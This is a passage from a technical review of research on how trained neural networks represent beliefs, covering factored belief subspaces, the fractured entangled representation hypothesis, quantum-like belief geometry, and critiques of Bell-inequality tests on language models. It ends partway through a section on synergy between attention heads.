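Shai and colleagues found the subspace for each source by varying that source's outputs while holding the other four sequences fixed, and measuring how the activations changed. After training, the five sources needed 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when counted together, so their subspaces overlapped only slightly. Equal counts would show only that the subspaces share no direction, although Shai and colleagues treat them as a sign of orthogonality. Two lines at 45°, for example, span two dimensions without being orthogonal. A second measure, based on the angles between subspaces, tests orthogonality directly. By this measure, the two main directions for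 each source overlapped substantially with those for the others before training and much less afterwards.

These measurements come from the last layer, where the output step gives another reason to expect a factored form. That step takes weighted sums of the activations and exponentiates them with softmax. When the sources are independent, the probability of a token is a product of five probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum of five terms. Together these terms vary in at most 12 directions, which are enough to compute the output. The last layer's low dimension could therefore reflect the form of the output rather than a general way of storing beliefs.

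The token embeddings, at the other end of the network, make it less likely that this explanation is complete. After training, the embedding matrix had about 12 non-negligible singular values. That is the number needed to encode the five outputs separately, since an output with three possible values takes two directions and an output with four takes three. The network had therefore learned which tokens shared an output value from the sequence statistics alone.

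The result also held when the sources formed a chain, with each source's transition probabilities depending on earlier outputs. It took 10 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance in the activations.

### Factoring even when it costs accuracy

Shai and colleagues then made the factored form inexact by replacing between 0.1% and 50% of the tokens with random ones, much like the faulty report above. At every noise level, the activations shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They expanded later, as the network learned the dependence between the sources. The final number of dimensions was close to the noise-free result with up to 5% noise, and clearly higher with 10% or more.

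This is their main evidence for what they call the Factored World Hypothesis, which is that transformers are biased towards storing beliefs in low-dimensional orthogonal subspaces, even when a joint representation would be more accurate.

If training picks up the most useful patterns first, a network could learn beliefs about the separate bits before the dependence between them, even with no special preference for factoring. In the two-bit example, the report reduces the observer's uncertainty by 1.15 bits, from 2 to 0.85, and beliefs about the separate bits capture 1.06 bits of that reduction, or 92%.

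Data in which the dependence between the parts matters more than the parts themselves could help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the report shows only whether the two bits agree. Each bit is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so a factored belief contains nothing useful. Adding random noise to independent sources does not create this situation.

Recurrent networks gave weaker results. A simple recurrent network with 32 memory units needed about 10 dimensions, like the transformer, but one with 64 units needed about 16. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), a more elaborate recurrent design, used more dimensions even with 32 units. A recurrent network with 256 units had room for the joint form, but its activations were still much closer to the factored prediction. Shai and colleagues leave open whether the architecture or the course of training explains these differences.

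### Beliefs about interacting agents

Ehrlich and colleagues used a similar transformer to predict two agents in a feedback loop. The first was a version of Mess3 whose probabilities depended on the second agent's actions. The second had two memory states and two actions. Representing a joint belief about this pair takes 11 dimensions, while a factored belief takes 5.

By the end of training, linear probes explained at least 99.2% of the variance in the beliefs about both agents on held-out sequences (R² ≥ 0.992). When Ehrlich and colleagues swapped the agents' roles, probes reached a baseline R² of at least 0.83 before any training. Even random weights pass on information about recent tokens, and in such short sequences a few recent tokens largely determine the beliefs. Training raised this R² to at least 0.998, cutting the unexplained variance from as much as 17% to at most 0.2%.

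They also fitted probes to beliefs taken from the wrong sequences. These probes failed throughout training, which rules out the probes simply memorising their data. But an untrained network would also pass this check, so the comparison with random weights is still needed to show what training added.

To find out whether the network uses the beliefs, they edited them, a method they call belief patching:

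1. Fit a linear map from the beliefs about both agents to the activations in the last layer.
2. Take the belief about one agent from another sequence.
3. Use the map to calculate how the activations should change, and add that change.
4. Compare the network's new prediction with the exact prediction for the edited combination of beliefs.

The edits closed about 98% of the gap between the original prediction and the target. Partial edits, which moved a belief only some of the way, produced predictions close to the correct intermediate ones. This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, especially because some edited combinations never occur in the data. Ehrlich and colleagues report that edits based on the probes were less reliable, because a probe may pick up directions that correlate with a belief but have little influence on the output.

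However, they made the edits after the last layer, where only normalisation and the output step remain. Patching therefore shows that the network's output depends on the beliefs in the expected way, but not that earlier layers update the belief about each agent separately.

The method worked less well on two other feedback loops, both of which contained an agent based on the two-state source from the start of this section. In one loop, the edits closed 74% of the gap for one agent and 90% for the other. In the second loop, they closed 69% for one agent, but editing the other left the prediction further from its target than making no edit (−41%). Adjusting the edit to avoid directions that encode the partner's belief raised this last figure only to 14%.

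Ehrlich and colleagues do not know why these edits failed. Overlap between the agents' subspaces does not explain it, since the overlap was 13–58% across all the loops, including those that worked. The beliefs were therefore separable, but not stored in strictly orthogonal subspaces. The cause may be that the two-state source can never emit a 0 from state A, which gives some tokens a probability of exactly zero. The logarithms used in the output step change very steeply near zero, so a linear edit may miss its target.

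### More agents and hidden actions

The advantage of factoring should grow with the number of agents. Ehrlich and colleagues tested this with a version of the game "telephone", in which a central hub passes each agent's output to the next agent. With three states and three actions per agent, N agents need up to 9^N − 1 dimensions in joint form but only 8N in factored form. For three agents, that is 728 dimensions compared with 24.

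These are upper limits, and fewer dimensions are enough to explain 95% of the variance. By that measure, exact joint beliefs need 19, 52 and 124 dimensions for three, four and five agents, between 2.5 and 11 times as many as exact factored beliefs need. The transformers' dimension counts were within one of those for the exact factored beliefs. Ehrlich and colleagues note that such counts can miss features that share directions in superposition.

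Hiding one agent's actions removes the advantage. An observer who can't see the action x has to sum the updates for every possible x, and although each update is a tensor product, the sum usually isn't. With three possible actions, a single step can turn a product into a sum of three products, just as adding terms can raise a function's separation rank.

To test this, they paired two agents with five memory states and three possible outputs each. When the observer saw all the outputs, 8 dimensions captured 95% of the variance in the exact beliefs. When either agent's outputs were hidden, it took about 22. The trained transformers needed 16 dimensions on average with full information, and 28 or 27 with one agent's outputs hidden, depending on which agent it was. Hiding outputs raised the number in all ten comparisons, though in one case by only two dimensions. At a threshold of 80% of the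 variance, there was no consistent difference.

### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) propose in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training tends to produce badly organised networks, with representations that are "fractured" and "entangled". A representation is fractured when the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled when things that should be independent interfere with each other. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

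Kumar and colleagues' main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing which ones would have offspring. A small neural network draws each picture by turning each pixel's coordinates into a colour. They took the network behind a picture of a skull, converted it to a standard layered form, and used gradient descent to train a second network of the same shape to draw the same picture. The two outputs look identical.

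Because the only inputs are coordinates, each neuron's activity over all inputs can be displayed as an image. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appears early and persists, and some neurons correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network, no layer before the output is symmetric. Changing single weights in the Picbreeder network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while such changes in the trained network distort the picture. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast for a picture of a butterfly.

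Kumar and colleagues consider it unlikely that the trained network is well organised along directions that do not line up with its neurons. Its activity looked disordered in another set of axes too. Changing many weights at once in random directions also distorted the trained skull, while the Picbreeder skull still varied in meaningful ways. This weight test does not depend on any choice of axes for the activations.

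A result from one picture may not hold for training in general. The second network was trained on every pixel, so it could reach a perfect score by learning the two halves separately, and nothing rewarded it for using the symmetry. Picbreeder's users, by contrast, kept choosing pictures whose variations they found interesting, which favours networks that vary in orderly ways. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry long before the skull did. Kumar and colleagues note that training on many skulls might lead a network to represent symmetry only once.

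Kumar and colleagues' evidence about language models is less direct. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials but failed every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 did not make this mistake. An image generator from 2025 could add an extra thumb to a man's hand but not to an ape's. These failures are consistent with separate mechanisms for similar tasks, but a single mechanism that works badly on unusual inputs could also cause them. Studies of networks' internals offer better support. Kumar and colleagues cite research finding that a transformer trained on the board game Othello had learned many narrow rules about particular squares instead of the general rules.

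Shai and colleagues respond in a single sentence that their work gives reason for optimism about representations. But the two groups measured different things. A transformer could keep its beliefs about two agents in separate subspaces and still compute each belief with many special-case rules. The training data differed too. A transformer that predicts five sources has far too many combinations to memorise, so separating the sources improves its predictions, whereas finding symmetry doesn't help the skull network. Each result could be typical of its own setting.

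### Does the organisation matter for later learning?

Two of the hypothesis's originators have since tested one of its practical consequences. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied why networks lose old abilities when they learn new ones. Their simplest task is the function y = |x|. A network can compute it as

k × (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x))

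with a single weight k that controls the slope on both sides. Lehman and Stanley trained networks on positive x only, first towards a different slope and then back to the original, and repeated the cycle many times. They then measured the error for negative x. Hand-built networks with a shared slope forgot much less than networks trained from scratch. Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage when the task was to draw pictures.

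However, they chose changes that suited the unified networks. If the slope needed to change only for positive x, a shared weight would change it for negative x too. Even suitable changes could destroy the shared structure when the new slope was too far from the old one. Gradient descent may also adjust a weight that affects only positive x, causing the two sides to diverge. Training new networks to imitate unified representations also reduced forgetting, which suggests that the organisation itself affects forgetting, at least in networks this small.

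### What remains untested in large models

No experiment described here tests whether a large pretrained language model factors its beliefs. The experiments on beliefs depend on knowing the sources. For ordinary text, nobody can vary one source while holding the others fixed, or calculate the correct predictive vectors. Without those vectors, there are no expected numbers of dimensions, like the 10 and 135, to compare with a measurement.

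Shai and colleagues argue that large models are under even more pressure to factor, because they have so much to represent. The arithmetic partly supports this, since a joint belief about 20 yes-or-no facts needs 1,048,575 dimensions and a residual stream typically has thousands. That rules out the full joint form, but it does not show that every fact has its own subspace. A model could divide the 20 facts into four groups of five and store each group jointly, which takes only 4 × 31 = 124 dimensions.

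Text also often violates the condition that makes factoring exact. If a review calls a four-hour film "brief", the writer may be joking or mistaken. Evidence of a joke makes a mistake less likely, so a reader's beliefs about the two are no longer independent. Like the observer of a hidden agent, the reader sees the words but not the separate causes behind them. The factored form might still be a good approximation, depending on the text.

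The same data may have several factored descriptions, and Ehrlich and colleagues leave open which one a transformer would learn. They suggest looking for the parts with sparse dictionary learning, which describes each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. One could first try this on transformers like theirs, where the correct parts are known.

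## Does a quantum-like representation make a network non-classical?

Two of the five sources that Shai and colleagues' transformer learned to separate were copies of a process called the Bloch Walk. The entries of its predictive vector describe the state of a qubit instead of giving the usual probabilities of hidden states. No hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate the same sequences, yet Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) found in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* that ordinary networks trained on the process arrange their activations like the qubit's states.

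### A process that needs only one qubit

The Bloch Walk emits the tokens 0, 1, 2 and 3. The belief of an observer who has seen some of them is a point (x, z) in a disc of radius 1, which is a slice through the ball that physicists use to picture the states of a qubit. With the parameters from the experiments, the probabilities of the next token are

P(0) = 0.25 + 0.0687z and P(1) = 0.25 − 0.0687z

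P(2) = 0.25 + 0.0687x and P(3) = 0.25 − 0.0687x

and a 0 changes the belief to

z′ = (0.0687 + 0.25z) / P(0) and x′ = −0.2404x / P(0)

For a 1, the sign of 0.0687 changes and P(1) replaces P(0). The rules for 2 and 3 are the same with x and z exchanged.

The observer's belief starts at (0, 0), where all tokens are equally likely. A 0 moves the belief to (0, 0.275), which raises the probability of another 0 to 26.9%. If a 2 comes next, the belief moves to (0.275, −0.264), so a 1 is more likely than a 0. If the 2 comes before the 0, the belief ends at (−0.264, 0.275) instead.

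These updates have the same form as those of a hidden Markov model, but the tokens' matrices contain negative numbers. Riechers and colleagues call this a generalised hidden Markov model. A change of coordinates may remove the negative entries, so they don't rule out a classical model. But no classical model with finitely many hidden states can generate the Bloch Walk. In a classical model with n hidden states, every belief is a mixture of n states of certainty, whereas a qubit has infinitely many unmixed states, which form the edge of the disc.

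Even finite quantum systems cannot generate some processes, such as the three-token Moon process. Three numbers, plus one matrix for each token, still describe the Moon process exactly. Riechers and colleagues call it "post-quantum" because it belongs to a family of hypothetical theories more general than quantum mechanics.

### The geometry of the activations

Riechers and colleagues trained transformers, LSTMs and two other kinds of recurrent network on sequences of eight tokens. They fitted a linear probe with a constant term to predict the exact beliefs from the activations of all four layers. They computed the cosine similarity between every pair of beliefs, using first the probe's output and then the exact values. The table shows how well the two sets of similarities agreed for transformers and LSTMs.

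| Process | Smallest exact model | Agreement with that model (R²) | Agreement with a classical approximation (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | Three hidden states | 0.99–1.00 | 0.50–0.88 |
| Bloch Walk | One qubit | 0.99–1.00 | 0.42–0.56 |
| Moon | Post-quantum | 0.99–1.00 | 0.36 |

Networks with random weights gave much larger probe errors, so the geometry comes from training. On the Bloch Walk, the error fell by more than 80% within the first 20 to 40 rounds of training.

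The comparison with classical approximations is less informative. The approximation predicts the next token from only the last three, so for the Bloch Walk it has 4³ = 64 states. Once three tokens have appeared, its state is fully determined, so any two of its beliefs are either identical or orthogonal. There is no reason to expect a network to represent beliefs this way. The agreement is poor even for Mess3, a classical process, so poor agreement is not evidence of anything quantum. A fairer comparison would use a hidden Markov model with a few dozen states, fitted to the data. It could not match the process exactly, but its beliefs might lie close to the same disc after a linear map.

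For all three processes, the belief is also a linear function of the next-token probabilities. In the Bloch Walk, for example, z = (P(0) − P(1))/0.137. So x and z can be computed from the output of any network that predicts the next token well. The softmax barely affects this linear relationship, because log P(0) − log P(1) is almost exactly proportional to z. Some of the agreement in the table therefore follows from accurate prediction.

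A fourth process, FRDN, helps to separate the belief from the next-token probabilities. It requires a quantum system with three levels and emits only two tokens, so one number fixes the next-token probabilities, while the belief varies in three directions. Linear fits recovered its belief geometry well from all four kinds of network too, which suggests that the networks store information about tokens beyond the next one. But one of the two tokens resets the process completely, so sequences of up to eight tokens produce at most 16 different beliefs. With so few beliefs, a good linear fit is easier to achieve.

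### Why ordinary hardware is enough

Riechers and colleagues write that no finite classical circuit could do what these networks do, although the networks themselves run on classical circuits. "Classical" here refers to a model with a finite list of mutually exclusive memory states. The networks' activations are instead vectors of real numbers, and a short program can store x and z and apply the rules above.

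The program is only approximate, because a computer rounds its numbers. Two 32-bit numbers have at most 2⁶⁴ combinations of values, so the program is a finite classical machine with enough states to keep its errors tiny. The theorem rules out an exact finite model but allows very good approximations.

Whether a qubit could generate the data also depends on the data, not on the network. Riechers and colleagues point out that many different devices can produce the same process, and that the geometry of the beliefs depends only on the process. The network receives tokens and learns which contexts lead to similar futures, and for the Bloch Walk those similarities happen to form a disc.

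They also note that the memory saving arises because the states of certainty need not be orthogonal and can change in more ways than classical states can, not because systems are combined by tensor product. The result is therefore not evidence of entanglement in the network.

Tensor products make large quantum systems hard to imitate, because a network may need up to 4^N dimensions for a model with N qubits. Riechers and colleagues estimate that imitating a quantum computer with 4,000 error-corrected qubits, roughly the number needed to break RSA encryption, would require at least 2⁴⁰⁰¹ − 2 neurons, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

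### What a Bell test requires

Physicists detect entanglement between separated systems with Bell inequalities, which limit the correlations that any shared history can produce. The most common is named CHSH after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. Alice chooses between two measurements, A and A′, and Bob between B and B′. Every result is +1 or −1. Let E(A,B) be the average product of their results when they choose A and B, and define

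S = E(A,B) + E(A,B′) + E(A′,B) − E(A′,B′)

Suppose that shared information, fixed in advance, determines the result of every possible measurement. Call these results a, a′, b and b′. In each run,

ab + ab′ + a′b − a′b′ = a(b + b′) + a′(b − b′)

If b and b′ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is ±2. If they differ, the first is zero and the second is ±2. The total is therefore always 2 or −2, so its average lies between −2 and 2. Adding independent random choices on either side doesn't change these limits.

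The derivation needs two assumptions, which Sienicki (2026) sets out in a comment on tests with language models:

- **Factorisation:** given the shared information, each result depends only on the measurement made on that side.
- **Measurement independence:** the shared information does not depend on which measurements Alice and Bob choose.

Measurements on the two halves of a Bell state can exceed the limit. If Alice rotates her measurement by 0° or 45° and Bob rotates his by 22.5° or −22.5°, S is 2√2, or about 2.83. This is the Tsirelson bound, the most that quantum mechanics allows. The formula itself allows values up to 4.

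A program whose parts share memory can reach S = 4. It picks r = +1 or −1 at random and gives Alice the result r. It gives Bob r as well, unless the choices are A′ and B′, in which case it gives him −r. The correlation is then −1 for A′ and B′ and 1 for the other three pairs, so S = 4. Bob's result depends on Alice's choice, which violates factorisation.

Neither Alice's nor Bob's results show the violation on their own, because each side's outcomes are 50/50 whatever the other chooses. Showing that one side's choices don't affect the other's averages is therefore not enough to rule out communication. The experimenters have to prevent it, ideally by placing the parts so far apart that light couldn't carry a message between them in time. Two attention heads or token positions in a transformer can't meet this requirement, since later layers read what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream.

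### The Animal Acts

Researchers in quantum cognition use the mathematics of quantum theory to describe human judgements. *Quantum Entanglement in Concept Combinations* (2013) describes a test in which people choose a good example of "The Animal Acts". The choices are a horse or a bear in measurement A, a tiger or a cat in A′, "growls" or "whinnies" in B, and "snorts" or "meows" in B′. In each joint test, people choose one of four combinations, such as "the horse whinnies". Among 81 people, S was 2.42, above the limit of 2. The minus sign in S was on E(A,B) instead of E(A′,B′), which doesn't change the limit.

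In *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*, Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2025) gave the same test to ChatGPT and Gemini. The values were 2.25 and 2.12 with a prompt that encouraged imaginative answers, 3.09 and 4 with a neutral prompt, and 4 for both models in a guided conversation.

Common knowledge about animals explains these numbers. Someone who always picks the most natural phrase could answer "the horse whinnies", "the horse snorts", "the tiger growls" and "the cat meows", which gives exactly 4. The choice of sound depends on which animals are on offer, which would be signalling in a Bell test. In the human data, 31% of people chose "growls" over "whinnies" when the animals were a horse and a bear, compared with 86% when the animals were a tiger and a cat.

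A method called Contextuality-by-Default corrects for signalling. It adds up how much the average result of each measurement changes with the measurement on the other side. The data count as contextual only if S exceeds 2 + Δ, where Δ is that total. Lo, Sadrzadeh and Mansfield (2024), in *Quantum-Like Contextuality in Large Language Models*, give the general formula, which can be applied to the published tables. Δ is 3.78 for the human data and 3.75 for ChatGPT with the imaginative prompt, so S would have to exceed 5.7, but it can't be larger than 4. For the neutral prompt, one row of ChatGPT's table conflicts with a correlation given in the text, but Δ is above 4 whichever is correct. None of these data sets shows more dependence than direct influence can explain.

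Aerts and colleagues use "entanglement" for the way words lose their independence when combined, and do not claim that anything physically quantum happens in people or chatbots. They distinguish location in space from semantic context, and say a violation shows that no single classical probability distribution covers all the answers. They can describe the human data with either non-product states or non-product measurements. *Bell's Inequalities and Entanglement in Corpora of Italian Language* (Aerts, Geriente and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes entanglement as "contextual updating", whatever the entities are.

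This is mathematically correct, but the frequencies of "growls" already show it, since a single distribution over all four choices would give "growls" one probability, not two. The value of S adds no further evidence. An ordinary model with a separate distribution for each question also fits the data perfectly. The quantum description would be more convincing if it predicted new answers better than such models, or with fewer adjustable parameters.

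Sienicki makes a similar objection and adds that a value of 4 cannot mean "stronger" quantum entanglement, because it exceeds the quantum maximum. The comment also questions a second finding, that word frequencies in stories follow Bose–Einstein statistics, which describe particles such as photons. Aerts and colleagues define a word's energy from its frequency rank. With energy equal to rank, the Bose–Einstein formula can become approximately

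frequency ≈ 1/(constant + constant × rank)

for common words, which is close to Zipf's law, a familiar regularity of word frequencies. A good fit therefore doesn't require a quantum mechanism.

### Separate instances of a language model

A better imitation of a Bell test would give Alice's and Bob's questions to separate copies of a model. *A quantum semantic framework for natural language processing* (2025) introduced such a protocol, and *The production of meaning in the processing of natural language* (Agostino, Le Thien and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 32 models. Four instances with no shared state interpret a sentence containing two ambiguous words, such as "bank" and "bat". Each instance has a different persona, such as a foreign surgeon or a bus driver. Another call to the model classifies each interpretation as one of two standard meanings.

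Agostino and colleagues varied the word pair, the word order and the sampling settings, and ran ten trials per configuration. S was above 2 or below −2 in 577 of the 1,621 configurations (35.6%). The absolute value of S ranged from about 0.3 to 4.

If the instances share only the sentence and the model's weights, each answer depends only on that instance's persona. This is the factorisation condition, so the long-run value of S can't exceed 2, and these results can't reflect a true violation.

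Chance can easily produce values slightly above 2 in small samples. If every instance always chooses the same meaning, all four correlations are 1 and S is exactly 2, which is close to where the models' distributions peak. If each correlation is then estimated from ten separate runs, one unusual answer can lower the subtracted correlation from 1 to 0.8 and raise S to 2.2. Showing a violation would require comparing the 35.6% with the share that independent instances produce by chance.

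If all four instances answer in the same run, and each contributes the same answer to both of its products, the algebra above makes S equal to 2 or −2 in every run, so even chance can't push it beyond those values. Values near 4 would therefore have to come from very few usable trials or from how the calculation combines the answers. Each instance interprets both words, so different products might use different answers from the same instance.

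Agostino and colleagues conclude that no assignment of fixed meanings to internal states can account for the correlations, and that this limits what studies of a model's internals can explain. Even a genuine violation would not support this conclusion. Activations depend on the whole prompt, and researchers can study them without assuming otherwise. Activation patching, a common method, measures the effects of context by copying activations from one context into another. The weights, the prompt and the sampling procedure also give a complete classical account of every answer's probability, though that account may be hard to summarise.

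### Sentences that contradict each other

Lo and colleagues tested for contextuality on a much larger scale with BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. A set of results is contextual if no single joint distribution over the answers to all the questions can reproduce them. They built sets of three sentences like these about an apple and a strawberry:

1. One of them is red, and the same one is round.
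2. One of them is round, and the same one is sweet.
3. One of them is sweet, and the other one is red.

If the first two are true, the red fruit is also the sweet one, which contradicts the third. BERT processed each sentence separately and gave the probability that its first half refers to the apple or the strawberry. The words "same" and "other" determined the rest of the table.

They generated almost 52 million such sets from Simple English Wikipedia and tested them for contextuality using two criteria that allow for signalling. They found that 0.148% of the sets were contextual under the criterion based on sheaf theory, a branch of mathematics, and 71.1% were contextual under the other, Contextuality-by-Default.

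Because the contradiction is built into the sentences, BERT's probabilities affect only the amount of signalling. A set passes the sheaf criterion if BERT gives each noun a probability between about 42% and 58% in all three sentences, so every set would pass if a fair coin flip replaced BERT. A model can also pass the Contextuality-by-Default criterion when its probabilities don't depend on the adjectives. For example, if BERT chose "apple" with 95% probability in every sentence, Δ would be 1.8, which is below the limit of 2 for sets of three.

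Lo and colleagues found that sets were more likely to be contextual if BERT's vectors for the two nouns were close together, although the correlation was weak. They derive this link from BERT's output step, where similar vectors tend to get similar scores, which moves the probabilities towards 50%. The experiment therefore shows which nouns BERT represents as interchangeable. But it involves no separated parts, and its most contextual results occur where BERT gives the two nouns equal probability.

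### Classical entanglement in a beam of light

A laser beam has a polarisation, the direction in which its electric field oscillates, and a spatial mode, the pattern of the field across the beam. In a simple beam, the field is a product of the two, with the same polarisation everywhere. Other beams have fields of the form

U = f₁g₁ + f₂g₂

where f₁ and f₂ are spatial patterns and g₁ and g₂ are polarisations. If both pairs are orthogonal and the two terms are equally strong, the amplitudes form the matrix of a Bell state. The polarisation then varies across the beam. Researchers call this classical entanglement or non-separability.

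*Bell-like inequality for spin-orbit separability of a classical laser beam* (Borges, 2009) describes an inequality that tests whether a beam is separable in this sense. The fractions of light that pass through the filters follow the same formula as the probabilities for a Bell state, so S can reach 2.83 with an ordinary bright laser.

This does not show nonlocality, because both properties belong to the same beam, as *Quantifying classical entanglement using polarimetry* (2015) stresses. No one can take the polarisation to one laboratory and the spatial mode to another. *Entanglement in Classical Optics* (2013) considers beams that travel along separate paths and still finds no nonlocal effect, because measuring a classical wave in one place does not collapse its state elsewhere.

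*Novel States of Classical Light and Noncontextuality* (2012) concludes that neither non-separability nor the violation of a Bell inequality is specific to quantum mechanics. The conclusion about Bell inequalities holds only for tests that don't separate the parts, such as those on a single beam. Non-separable classical light still has practical uses, such as imitating some quantum algorithms that don't need nonlocality.

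The rows and columns of a weight matrix resemble the two properties of a beam because, in both cases, one can't be sent to one experimenter and the other to a second.

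## Can the analogy handle dependence among more than two parts?

Each entanglement measure discussed so far applies to entanglement between two groups of parts. We can divide three qubits into two groups in three ways, each separating one qubit from the other two. But the results for all three divisions together don't always show how the qubits depend on one another.

The Schmidt decomposition has no general counterpart for three parts. The natural extension is to write a state as a sum of terms λₖ aₖ ⊗ bₖ ⊗ cₖ, where the a's are orthogonal to one another, as are the b's and the c's. A normalised three-qubit state with real amplitudes has seven free parameters, but such a sum has only four (a rotation angle for each qubit and the relative size of the two λ's). Most three-qubit states therefore can't be written this way.

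### GHZ and W states

*Tripartite entanglement* (2019) distinguishes three cases. All three qubits may be independent, two may be entangled while the third is separate, or all three may be entangled together. The standard examples of the last case are the GHZ state, named after Greenberger, Horne and Zeilinger, and the W state:

GHZ = (000 + 111)/√2

W = (001 + 010 + 100)/√3

The three-qubit GHZ and W states look similar across any two-way cut. Both have Schmidt rank 2, and the entropy is 1 bit for GHZ and 0.92 bits for W. Yet Dür, Vidal and Cirac proved in *Three qubits can be entangled in two inequivalent ways* that operations on the separate qubits can't turn either state into the other, even with a small probability of success. If one qubit is lost, the other two are still entangled in a W state, but in a GHZ state they are only correlated, like two coins that always agree.

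The proof relies on tensor rank, the smallest number of product states that add up to a given state. *The Tensor Rank of the Tripartite State |W⟩^⊗n* (2009) notes that tensor rank equals Schmidt rank when there are two parts. The GHZ state has tensor rank 2 and the W state has tensor rank 3.

Two terms aren't enough for W. Its amplitudes form two matrices, one for each value of the first qubit. Apart from the factor 1/√3, the first has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the second has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). If W were a sum of two product states, weighted sums of these matrices would include two rank-one matrices that aren't multiples of each other. But x times the first plus y times the second has determinant −x², which is zero only if x is zero, so the only rank-one sums are multiples of the second matrix. Invertible operations on separate qubits turn products into products, so they can't change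 the number of terms a state needs.

This result concerns single copies. *Obtain W-state from GHZ-state with asymptotic rate 1* (2013) shows that a large number of GHZ states can be converted into almost as many W states.

Suppose each hidden unit in one of the bilinear layers described earlier multiplies a weighted sum of one input, (x₀, x₁), by a weighted sum of another, (y₀, y₁). The number of hidden units the layer needs is then the tensor rank of its coefficient array. The GHZ array gives the outputs x₀y₀ and x₁y₁, which take two units. The W array gives x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ and x₀y₀, which take three, even though the two arrays have the same rank across every two-way cut.

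However, tensor rank is hard to use on real networks. Computing it is NP-hard even for three parts, as *Tensor Rank and Stochastic Entanglement Catalysis for Multipartite Pure States* (2010) points out, so no known method is efficient for all arrays. It is also sensitive to noise, because states of rank 2 come arbitrarily close to W, according to *Entanglement classification and non-k-separability certification via Greenberger-Horne-Zeilinger-class fidelity* (2024). For example,

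[ (1, ε) ⊗ (1, ε) ⊗ (1, ε) − (1, 0) ⊗ (1, 0) ⊗ (1, 0) ] / ε

differs from 001 + 010 + 100 by about 1% when ε is 0.01. The two terms are about 100 times larger than their difference, which is how so few terms can come so close.

The rank can also depend on whether the terms may contain complex numbers. The array for multiplying two complex numbers, with outputs x₀y₀ − x₁y₁ and x₀y₁ + x₁y₀, has rank 2 if complex terms are allowed and rank 3 if all terms must be real. The physicists' classification therefore doesn't carry over unchanged to networks with real weights.

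### Three copies, or two bits and their parity

Ordinary random variables can also depend on one another in ways that two-way cuts miss. For example, three variables can all record the same coin toss, or two can record independent tosses while the third records their parity, which is 0 if the tosses agree and 1 if they differ.

| Quantity (bits) | Three copies | Two bits and their parity |
|---|---|---|
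| Entropy of each variable | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy of all three together | 1 | 2 |
| Mutual information, one against the other two | 1 | 1 |
| Mutual information between any two | 1 | 0 |
| Total correlation | 2 | 1 |
| O-information | +1 | −1 |

In both examples, the mutual information across any cut between one variable and the other two is 1 bit. But any one copy determines the other two, while any two variables in the parity example are independent.

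Total correlation is the sum of the separate entropies minus the joint entropy, which gives 3 − 1 = 2 for the copies and 3 − 2 = 1 for the parity example. It measures how much dependence there is in total, without showing what kind. Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying high-order interdependencies via multivariate extensions of the mutual information*, introduced the O-information to compare the kinds. For three variables, it is

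Ω = I(X₁:X₂) + I(X₁:X₃) − I(X₁:X₂X₃)

where the last term is the information that X₂ and X₃ together give about X₁. A positive value means that X₂ and X₃ mostly repeat each other's information about X₁, which is called redundancy. A negative value means that they reveal more together than separately, which is called synergy. The general definition doesn't single out any variable:

Ω = total correlation − [ H(all) − Σ H(Xⱼ given the others) ]

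The O-information, Ω, is zero for any two variables, so it detects only dependence that involves at least three. It measures the net balance of redundancy and synergy, so the two can cancel. For example, if three variables each hold one bit that is copied across all three and another bit from an independent parity set, Ω is 0 even though both redundancy and synergy are present.

Entanglement does not make this distinction. Taking square roots of the probabilities turns the three copies into the GHZ state and the parity example into (000 + 011 + 101 + 110)/2. Rotating each qubit of the GHZ state, so that 0 becomes (0 + 1)/√2 and 1 becomes (0 − 1)/√2, gives the second state. Rotating qubits individually doesn't change their entanglement, so every entanglement measure, including tensor rank, gives the same value for both states. So even an entanglement measure designed for three parts can't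 replace the O-information.

### Entanglement is hard to share, but bits are easy to copy

Entanglement between two qubits limits how entangled either can be with a third, a trade-off physicists call monogamy. If two qubits form a Bell state, neither can be correlated with a third, because the pair is in a pure state, which has zero entropy and so no mutual information with anything else. Partly entangled qubits can also be entangled with others. In a W state, all three pairs of qubits are entangled, but each pair is less entangled than a Bell state.

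Monogamy of entanglement doesn't limit how classical information is shared. We can copy a bit a thousand times, and every pair of copies will share the full bit. Transformers rely on this when attention copies information from one token into the residual stream at many later positions. Arguments that depend on monogamy therefore don't apply to activations.

No study seems to have applied a genuinely multipartite entanglement measure to the internals of a trained classical network. In the closest work, *A General Approach to Dropout in Quantum Neural Networks* (2023) measures multipartite entanglement in quantum circuits, and *Quantifying Unknown Entanglement by Neural Networks* (2021) trains ordinary networks to estimate the entanglement of three-qubit states. *Quantum Language Model with Entanglement Embedding for Question Answering* (2020) examines groups of three words in a quantum-inspired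 model, but measures only the entanglement between the first two words and the third. Researchers studying ordinary networks have measured redundancy and synergy instead.

### Synergy between attention heads

These studies often use partial information decomposition, which divides the information that two sources give about a target into four parts: what only the first source provides, what only the second provides, what either provides (redundancy), and what they provide only together (synergy). *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) explains that ordinary mutual information gives three equations for these four unknowns, so researchers have to choose a definition for one of them. A common choice sets the redundancy to the smaller of the two sources' separate mutual informations with the target.

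Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied a version of this method to attention heads:

1. They gave models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families six kinds of task and recorded the length of each head's output vector at each of 100 generated tokens.
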